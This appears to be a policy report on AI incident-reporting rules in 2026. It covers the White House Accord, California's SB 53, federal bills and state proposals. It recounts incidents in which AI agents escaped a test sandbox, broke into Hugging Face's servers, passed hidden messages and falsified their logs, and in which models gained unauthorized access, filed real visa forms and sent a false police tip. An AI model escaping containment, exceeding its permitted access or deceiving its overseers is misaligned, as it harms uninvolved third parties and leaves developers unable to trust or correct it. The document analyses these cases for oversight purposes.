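On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The Accord describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives their reports. None of these layers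 involves reporting an incident to a public authority.

The Accord has no evident legal force. It is not a statute, regulation or executive order, and it sets no penalties. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official compares it with the agreements the US government negotiates over foreign investments, which must be verifiable and enforceable. The companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The official points out that they used "will" only for their promise to meet regularly and establish standards.

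However, the Accord also contains a firmer sentence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as writing that their companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. If one of the companies never hired an auditor, a state could argue that this statement misled the public. The company could reply that the Accord set no deadline. The state would have a much stronger case if the company had repeated the commitment in its California framework with a deadline.

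Republic World also writes that the Accord "mandates" the four layers, although it describes the agreement as voluntary in its headline. A developer that repeated this mistake in its compliance records would claim a legal duty that does not exist. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

Keeping a voluntary commitment can also carry legal risks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns because the companies are competitors. The Accord does not exempt them from antitrust law.

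### Do enforceable promises make companies promise less?

If a state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, the company has a reason to promise less. A developer that takes two days to investigate an alert breaks its framework if it promised to investigate every alert within a day, but probably not if it promised only a "timely" investigation. California's good-faith exception applies to misleading statements, not to breaches of a framework, so it offers little protection here. But the Accord's main commitment is also vague, even though it carries no penalty, so enforcement can't be the only reason for vague promises.

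Supporters of enforceable frameworks can reply that the law sets minimum requirements for what a framework contains. California requires it to cover ten topics, including how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, and identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A large developer that leaves out a topic can face a penalty for publishing a noncompliant framework. It must also report critical safety incidents regardless of what its framework contains.

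This reply only partly answers the objection, because the law requires developers to describe their approach to each topic but mostly does not specify how strict it must be. A promise to "review alerts promptly and escalate serious ones" might be enough for much of incident response. Illinois's auditors would find few deviations from such a framework, however carefully they looked. Fixed requirements, such as the reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, leave less room for vague promises.

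## How did the rules work in the AI incidents of 2026?

California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the most serious known AI incident of the year, in which its models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI did report it to the EU. The public learned of this and other cases from the companies themselves, from a victim or from outside researchers. Where the dates are clear, most of the delay came before the developer knew about the incident.

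### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI describes in its technical report how agents running on two models got out through a flaw in an internal software service. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to the test. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into its systems, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this.

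Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. On July 19, an alert at OpenAI flagged other agents that were attacking OpenAI's research infrastructure. While investigating that alert on July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI published a notice about the incident on July 21 and later updated it to add that the agents had also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services (OpenAI, 2026).

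There had been warnings for weeks. By May 26, agents in other runs had used the same internal service to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this around then. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the service crashed, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, made fixes and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

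OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The May episode, 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face, would probably count as a control incident under the federal guidance of October 2026. A duty to report such events might have made OpenAI examine them more closely, but that duty would have relied on the judgment of staff like those who let the test continue on June 27.

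### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. In September, the company disclosed a fourth case, from January. The model in that case gained administrator access to a third party's machine and viewed one person's personal information, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

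OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, but Anthropic's models faced none in these four cases. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. The model in the January case seems to have mistaken the victim's machine for part of the exercise. In only 1% of its recorded reasoning did it consider that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic found the four cases by scanning 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models had done.

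Anthropic then extended the search to less severe events and published the results on October 9. It attributed most of these events to persistence, meaning that a model works around a restriction when it should stop. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several. One model ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation. Another reached paid public data without paying. A third was told to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

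The visa applications also became public that day. Anthropic did not name the agency involved, and the State Department said there were 20 applications. Their dates are uncertain because Hoefer's account implies May and August 2026, but PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a department official who dated 19 to August 2025 and one to May 2026.

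The false police tip came from a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of a suspect. A spam filter caught the tip, and no investigator saw it.

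The police case is harder to classify than the visa case, in which the model plainly crossed a limit by filing a real form instead of a practice one. Anthropic's instructions for the Philadelphia test banned logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The tip therefore counts as a control incident only if the operator had implicitly prohibited sending fiction to the police. That is a reasonable reading, but a company that wanted to avoid reporting could dispute it.

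Anthropic wrote that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development and safety, took a harsher view and referred to "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The unit told developers that notifying affected parties was "not optional", but PJ Media points out that it specified no penalty.

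### Where the time went

The table gives the dates for the three cases with the fullest public timelines. All are in 2026 unless marked.

| | Hugging Face breach | Visa applications | Philadelphia police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | July 11–13 | May, and August of 2025 or 2026 | July 18 |
| Developer found out | July 20 (first alert July 19) | Late September | September 28 |
| Developer told those affected | July 20 | October 8 | October 7 |
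| Developer told other authorities | European Commission, before going public | White House, October 9 | White House, October 9 |
| Developer went public | July 21 | October 9 | October 9 |
| Time until the developer knew | 9 days | Uncertain | 72 days |
| Further time until those affected heard | Less than a day | Roughly one to two weeks | 9 days |

The Philadelphia dates come from a police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). The police heard of the tip 81 days after the model sent it, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 of those days. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

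No reporting deadline would have helped much. If Anthropic had been required to notify the police within 24 hours of discovery, they would have heard on September 29 instead of October 7, shortening the 81-day delay by eight days. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened it by six. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on October 13, six days after Anthropic actually notified the police. Still, nine days from discovery to notice was a long time for a message that needed little more than the date and text of the tip.

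The other 72 days of delay depended on when Anthropic reviewed the test transcripts. Part of that delay probably arose because the review began in July with cybersecurity tests, in which models were not supposed to have internet access, and only later reached tests like the Philadelphia one. An automatic alert whenever a test agent submits a form to a live website might have caught the tip the same day.

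OpenAI was much quicker, but partly because of luck. The alert on July 19 concerned a second attack, inside OpenAI's own network, almost a week after the agents' last known actions at Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the server name. By the time OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 who was behind the intrusion, Hugging Face had already contained it, so the notice could not serve as a warning.

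### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

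The law's four types of critical safety incident show how the office could reach that conclusion, and which facts would have changed it.

| Type of incident | The Hugging Face breach | What would have made it reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt | Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and an injury that resulted from it |
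| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, which is one of the listed kinds, but with limited damage | Actual harm on a catastrophic scale (more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured); arguably less harm, if the attack could foreseeably have caused that much |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | The agents escaped OpenAI's controls, but nobody was hurt | One injury |
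| Deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Agents falsified some of their logs; the effect on catastrophic risk is debatable | Clear evidence that the deception made a catastrophe more likely |

The third type shows how much the result depended on chance. If the agents had instead broken into a hospital's network and disabled a system there, injuring one patient, OpenAI would have had to report the incident, even though its models had escaped and its safeguards had failed in the same way. Similarly, if the spam filter had passed on the police tip and officers had injured an innocent person during an arrest, Anthropic would have had to consider whether it had lost control of the model.

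Deception is the only type of reportable incident that requires no injury or damage, so it is the best basis for arguing that the breach was reportable. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the conditions for this type in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published in July, soon after OpenAI's announcement.

The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but unproven, because nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an independent review, which found, according to Mission Local, that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Snow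 had testified more than two weeks before the review was published.

The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition was probably met, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, not deception of its own staff or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena also consider it arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the condition as decisive and describes the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running, but that reads the exclusion too broadly.

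The remaining requirement, which they consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential damage somewhat, and this breach was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in losses. But agents that can defeat their developer's containment, falsify their logs and take over another company's servers would be dangerous if they targeted a power grid. The falsified logs matter most, because a developer that cannot trust its records may not be able to stop a worse attack in time. OpenAI could still reasonably have decided that the law did not require a report, but the evidence from August makes that decision harder to defend than it was in July.

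New York and Illinois will treat such a case the same way in 2027, because they copied California's definition. Their shorter deadlines would apply only if the incident met that definition.

### What OpenAI told the EU

On July 23 a European Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission of the breach, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Commission officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the companies' July incidents before announcing them, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. OpenAI therefore notified the Commission within about a day of connecting its agents to Hugging Face. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission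 could not yet fine anyone for breaking Article 55.

Much of the contrast with California arises because the Code has a category for such breaches and SB 53 does not. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act itself also required a report, but other lawyers dispute that.

OpenAI did not report every incident. Four outside researchers found that 3,103 agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used a German website for software developers as a message board between May 11 and July 2. The agents made 14,666 edits, and some also probed the site for security flaws, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Independent researchers also revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm that they had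 tried to exploit security flaws.

OpenAI filed no formal report on either case, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. However, when asked about the German website, a Commission spokesman quoted by ABC Color confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident, though he may have meant the report about Hugging Face. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible if the agents only left messages on a wiki, because the EU's definition requires serious harm, but weaker if they broke into anything. The Commission cannot easily tell which happened without a report from OpenAI.

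The two companies notified the Commission, but it wanted more information. Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The EU could make these requests because it has investigative powers, whereas California's emergency office has no comparable power under SB 53.

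### Was California's law too narrow?

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was comparing it unfavorably with SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would also have required annual outside audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that audits and further safety duties could have helped prevent such incidents. OpenAI's leadership opposed SB 1047, but the company has since asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

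One argument for leaving the threshold alone is that Hugging Face disclosed the breach within days, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later and also informed law enforcement and the EU. Another is that SB 53 is mainly a law about catastrophes, and this breach was an expensive nuisance for one technology company. If every security failure at an AI developer had to be reported, a small state office could spend its time on minor events and miss a serious one. Newsom's office adds that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change.

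That argument is right about the burden of reporting minor events, but the Hugging Face breach was not minor. Unreleased models broke through their developer's containment and attacked an uninvolved company without being instructed to. It is hard to think of a better early warning of the catastrophes the law is about. If the reporting threshold excludes this breach, the state will learn about loss of control mostly after someone has been hurt.

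The fact that disclosure happened anyway is also a weak defense. By the time OpenAI disclosed its role, its victim had already published an account of the attack and found OpenAI's server name in the evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long. In the German website and RubyGems cases, where no victim had announced an attack, outside researchers told the public first. Anthropic's disclosures are better evidence that companies will volunteer bad news. Philadelphia police knew nothing about the false tip until the company told them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Without that call, the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder. The visa forms were incomplete, so the State Department had no reason to look into them.

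Without the companies' voluntary accounts, the public would know that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and perhaps eventually that the agent was OpenAI's. It would probably not know that OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, or that staff had let a suspicious test continue in June. A mandatory California report would not have revealed these facts, because the state's short form does not require them. OpenAI's voluntary technical report is far more informative than anything SB 53 could have required, even with a lower reporting threshold.

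The companies decided what to leave out. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the organizations in its October report, saying that some had asked it to. OpenAI limited the review by METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had seen irregular activity in May. The reviewers agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their review therefore covers the agents' behavior in detail but omits the company's conduct, which a regulator would most want to check.

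Nobody outside the companies can count the incidents that developers kept to themselves or never found. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures, according to KQED. Meta has since disclosed unauthorized access by its own systems. The other developers may have had fewer incidents, searched less or disclosed less. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, complained at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public cannot check, because developers' reports to the state are confidential.

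## Which new reporting requirements are being proposed?

As of December 5, 2026, three bills in Congress would require AI developers to report incidents, but none has become law. The two with the most detailed reporting rules are the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Both would require developers to report a model's escape from their control even if nobody was hurt. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

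A White House task force is also considering mandatory reporting and should send President Trump its recommendations by about February 1, 2027.

| | AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger | Knowledge or reasonable belief that a listed behavior, theft, dangerous capability or near miss has occurred | Facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred |
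| Clock | 7 days; faster for imminent or ongoing danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Receiver | Secretary of Commerce | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; police for the 24-hour notice |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Status | Introduced June 25, 2026; in the House Energy and Commerce Committee | Introduced July 23, 2026; in the same committee; Trahan is revising it |

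### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran introduced his bill about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists him as the bill's only sponsor.

The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. It could base the threshold on what a model can do instead of how much computing power went into it. Developers would not have to report on a model until Commerce designated it.

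A designated developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of the following has happened:

- A model tries to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain access it should not have.
- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, steals them or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy them out of its environment.
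- A model proves able to give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- A model shows, without prompting, that it can substantially speed up AI research in a way that could have serious consequences for security or safety.
- One of these events was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but only luck or an outsider prevented it.

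Commerce could add other events by regulation.

Developers would therefore have to report some test results even when nothing had gone wrong. If routine testing showed that a new model could find and exploit flaws in power-grid software on a large scale, that result alone could start the seven-day reporting period.

The near-miss rule is narrow. For example, it would not apply if a developer's own network filter stopped an agent from breaking into a power company, because the developer's safeguard worked. The developer might still have to report the event, because the agent tried to gain unauthorized access.

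OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' early escapes under this bill if Commerce had designated the models. Like California's law, the bill excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but this test was not designed to elicit an escape. An OpenAI team noticed such behavior around May 26. If the team recognized the behavior as an escape, a report would have been due around June 2, more than five weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

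Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report within 48 hours if it revealed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, and within 30 days otherwise. Under the bill's text, evidence of a model improving itself would trigger the 48-hour deadline only if the danger was imminent or ongoing. Moran's announcement, as published in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, suggests that such evidence would always trigger it.

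A developer could send an incomplete first report but would have to add important facts as it learned them. Commerce could issue subpoenas, inspect records and order a company to correct its report. Courts and regulators generally could not use the report against the developer, though they could use evidence they obtained independently.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill with four cosponsors, two from each party. It uses California's four types of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury for two of them, so any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would count.

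The Hugging Face breach, which California officials judged to be below their threshold, would therefore probably have been reportable. But the bill does not define loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis from the Canary Institute, interprets the term as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and proposes adding a definition. The definition would matter most for cases like Anthropic's, in which the models had no barrier to break through.

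The reporting duty and the fines would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. In the three states with AI reporting laws, only large developers can be fined. The bill's sponsors cut the reporting deadline to 72 hours from the 15 days in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026.

A report would contain the same basic facts as in California, though the under secretary could require more by regulation. In its analysis, the Canary Institute criticizes the bill for giving the under secretary no power to investigate a report and dropping the June draft's whistleblower protection. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could sue for the federal penalties.

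The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model, including one that a company uses only internally, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought the House could vote in December on a package that included the bill. Trahan published a summary of major changes on November 19, but the full revised text was still not public ten days later, which leaves very little time for a December vote.

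### Other bills in Congress

Moran also sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The bill would require companies to report incidents and build the technical means to slow or shut down their models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to slow or shut down a model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill covers companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day. Lieu is one of three co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, so the bill may get more attention when Democrats take control of the House in January.

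Another bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9333), would make reporting easier by having NIST run a voluntary program and a national database for AI flaws and failures. These could collect the lesser events that a narrow mandatory list leaves out.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board within NIST. His proposal (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines frontier models by dangerous capabilities, including those that someone could add by modifying a model. A small model could therefore qualify even if its developer used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

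### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI.

After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip, the Force told AI companies to report incidents immediately. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the Force also expects companies to repair the damage and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," the Force warned, as quoted in Stan's (2026) *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

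UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the Force did not explain how it would check compliance. A developer would be unwise to ignore the demand, but it does not by itself create a legal duty.

Clayton said in a television interview on October 17 that the next step should be a timely and comprehensive reporting process through which companies and agencies can identify harm and coordinate their responses (MeriTalk, 2026). The Force is considering making reports mandatory (MeriTalk, 2026). On October 12, vice chair Scott Kupor said that developers must notify the government when problems arise. He also wants officials to be able to verify companies' safety claims (MeriTalk, 2026).

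The Force can recommend a reporting duty but cannot enact one. Trump could ask Congress for a law, write reporting terms into federal contracts or try to impose the duty under an existing statute. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on large training runs, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

The companies that signed the White House Accord have agreed on dates for their internal controls. They plan to have monitoring teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and want an independent oversight committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). That is the day before the Force's recommendations are due. The auditors may find incidents that a company missed but would not have to report them to the government.

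### Proposals in the states

OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger protection against models that bypass a developer's own security. Constantin writes that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to seek changes to the law.

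The word "could" in OpenAI's wording would bring in failed attempts, but the wording would exclude many other incidents because the conduct must threaten both security controls and confidential information. The Hugging Face breach fits because the agents downloaded private code, while the visa applications and the police tip do not because the models used public forms. The request is mainly about monitoring, so legislators would still have to decide whether a developer that detects such conduct must report it, and by when.

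As of December 5, this is a company's request and not a bill. California's new legislative session begins on December 7, and a new governor takes office in January.

In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul said in September that she would explore ways to build on the RAISE Act, according to WRFA. She has not committed to particular changes. The state's AI office, DIGIT, must include any changes it recommends in its annual reports, but it can use its rulemaking power without waiting for those reports.

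Utah may become the fourth state with a reporting law. HB 286, from Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's AI policy office within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the Senate majority leader, and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia has since won a Senate seat and plans to bring the bill back in the coming session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

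### NIST, Britain and Australia

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its main incident-response guide, but the revision would not create a reporting duty. NIST also plans to study what technical evidence an AI incident report should contain, and may update its log management guide, according to MeriTalk. Better logs could help developers discover incidents sooner. NIST has set no deadlines for this work. It plans to set up a group of outside experts and run practice exercises to find the most urgent gaps.

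British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, on November 30, 2026. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. Britain will seek support for the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. Such an agreement would normally affect developers only after governments wrote it into their own laws. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so a reporting duty in Britain is probably not coming soon.

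Australia's plans are more concrete. On November 10, its government announced that frontier AI companies operating there would have to report incidents promptly, and proposed a new regulator to enforce the requirement. A parliamentary committee has since recommended setting clear reporting deadlines and limiting regulators' use of the reports to impose penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). The government still has to turn the plan into law.

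### Could federal law replace the state rules?

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. States could not adopt or enforce any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those on fraud.

A company or state could dispute whether "new" includes laws that states passed before the federal one. The sponsors evidently meant it to include them, since Trahan's office told Saxena that the California, New York and Illinois laws would be "federalized".

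Developers might not have to report to either the states or the federal government for up to six months, because the ban on state rules has no delayed start date and Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for federal reports. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state duties in force until the federal channel opens. A similar gap could arise if a court struck down the federal duties but left the ban on state rules in place, according to the Canary Institute's analysis.

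The "floor preemption" described in Trahan's November summary would change the result. State laws more protective than the federal act would survive, and the act would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal 72-hour deadline would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline. New York's law is harder to judge because its deadline is the same as the federal one, its definition of an incident is narrower, and its maximum fine for repeat violations is higher but does not accrue daily. The revised bill would need to specify whether courts should compare whole laws or individual provisions.

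Tech companies want one national standard because different state rules raise their costs. Matt Schruers, who leads a tech trade group, argues that the burden is heaviest for small businesses, though few of them train models above the threshold in these laws. Critics reply that states have acted while Congress has not. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of this freeze. More than 200 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove the freeze.

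The Trump administration has tried to restrict state AI laws without a new statute. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that federal law already overrides some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. None of these steps has removed a reporting duty.

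### Which features are likely to become law?

The proposals share several features. Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's request all cover dangerous model behavior even when nobody has been injured, and all apply to models still in testing. The two detailed federal bills both send reports to the Commerce Department, start the reporting deadline when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and allow daily fines. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act combine reporting with a power to shut models down. Moran's bill and the Australian committee's recommendations would both limit the use of reports to punish the companies that file them.

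Of these proposals, only Moran's would require reports of dangerous capabilities and of near misses as a separate category, and only his would have Commerce tell congressional leaders about each report. Only the FRONTIER Act would override state reporting laws or let state attorneys general receive federal reports.

The change of control in the House makes it harder to predict which bill will advance. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that a Democratic House would work from the party's own framework, which might not be Trahan's bipartisan bill. The forecasts below therefore rely more on features that recur across the bills than on any one bill.

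| Forecast | Main reason | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| This Congress will almost certainly end without creating a duty to report AI incidents | The leading bill is still under revision, with less than a month left | Trump signs such a duty into law, perhaps as part of a larger bill |
| New York's and Illinois's reporting duties will very likely start on January 1, 2027 | Only a court, Congress or the states themselves could stop them | A court order or new law blocks or delays either duty |
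| The Super Intelligence Force will probably recommend mandatory reporting | Clayton calls the reporting process a central priority | Its published recommendations leave reporting voluntary |
| Congress will probably not enact a reporting duty in 2027 | Sponsors must start again, and the dispute over state laws continues | A federal reporting duty becomes law by December 31, 2027 |
| If Congress does enact one, it will probably cover loss of control without injury | Both detailed bills do, and the Hugging Face breach showed why it matters | The enacted law requires death or injury, as California's does |
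| California will probably broaden SB 53 in 2027 | OpenAI now supports a change, and the current law missed the year's most serious known incident | The 2027 session ends without an amendment that adds reportable incidents |

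## Which design choices for future rules are disputed?

The main disputes are over how much developers should have to report before anyone is hurt, and what courts, regulators and the public may do with the reports. Other industries provide precedents for most of the options. Evidence from AI is scarcer and comes almost entirely from the incidents of 2026.

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven design choices, which they call dimensions. The table lists the options for each, slightly simplified, and what California chose in SB 53.

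| Dimension | Options | California's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding companies to account | Mainly early warning, with fines for large developers that fail to report |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Frontier developers and the public report to the Office of Emergency Services |
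| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, plus stolen or altered weights if someone is hurt |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Harm, plus one kind of deception |
| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
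| What follows a report | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Sharing within government and an anonymized annual summary |

Changing one of these choices usually affects others. For example, if California required developers to report near misses, the Office of Emergency Services would need more staff, and developers would have a stronger case for asking that the reports not be used against them.

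### Near misses, tests and internal use

In *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, Zaheed Kara recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

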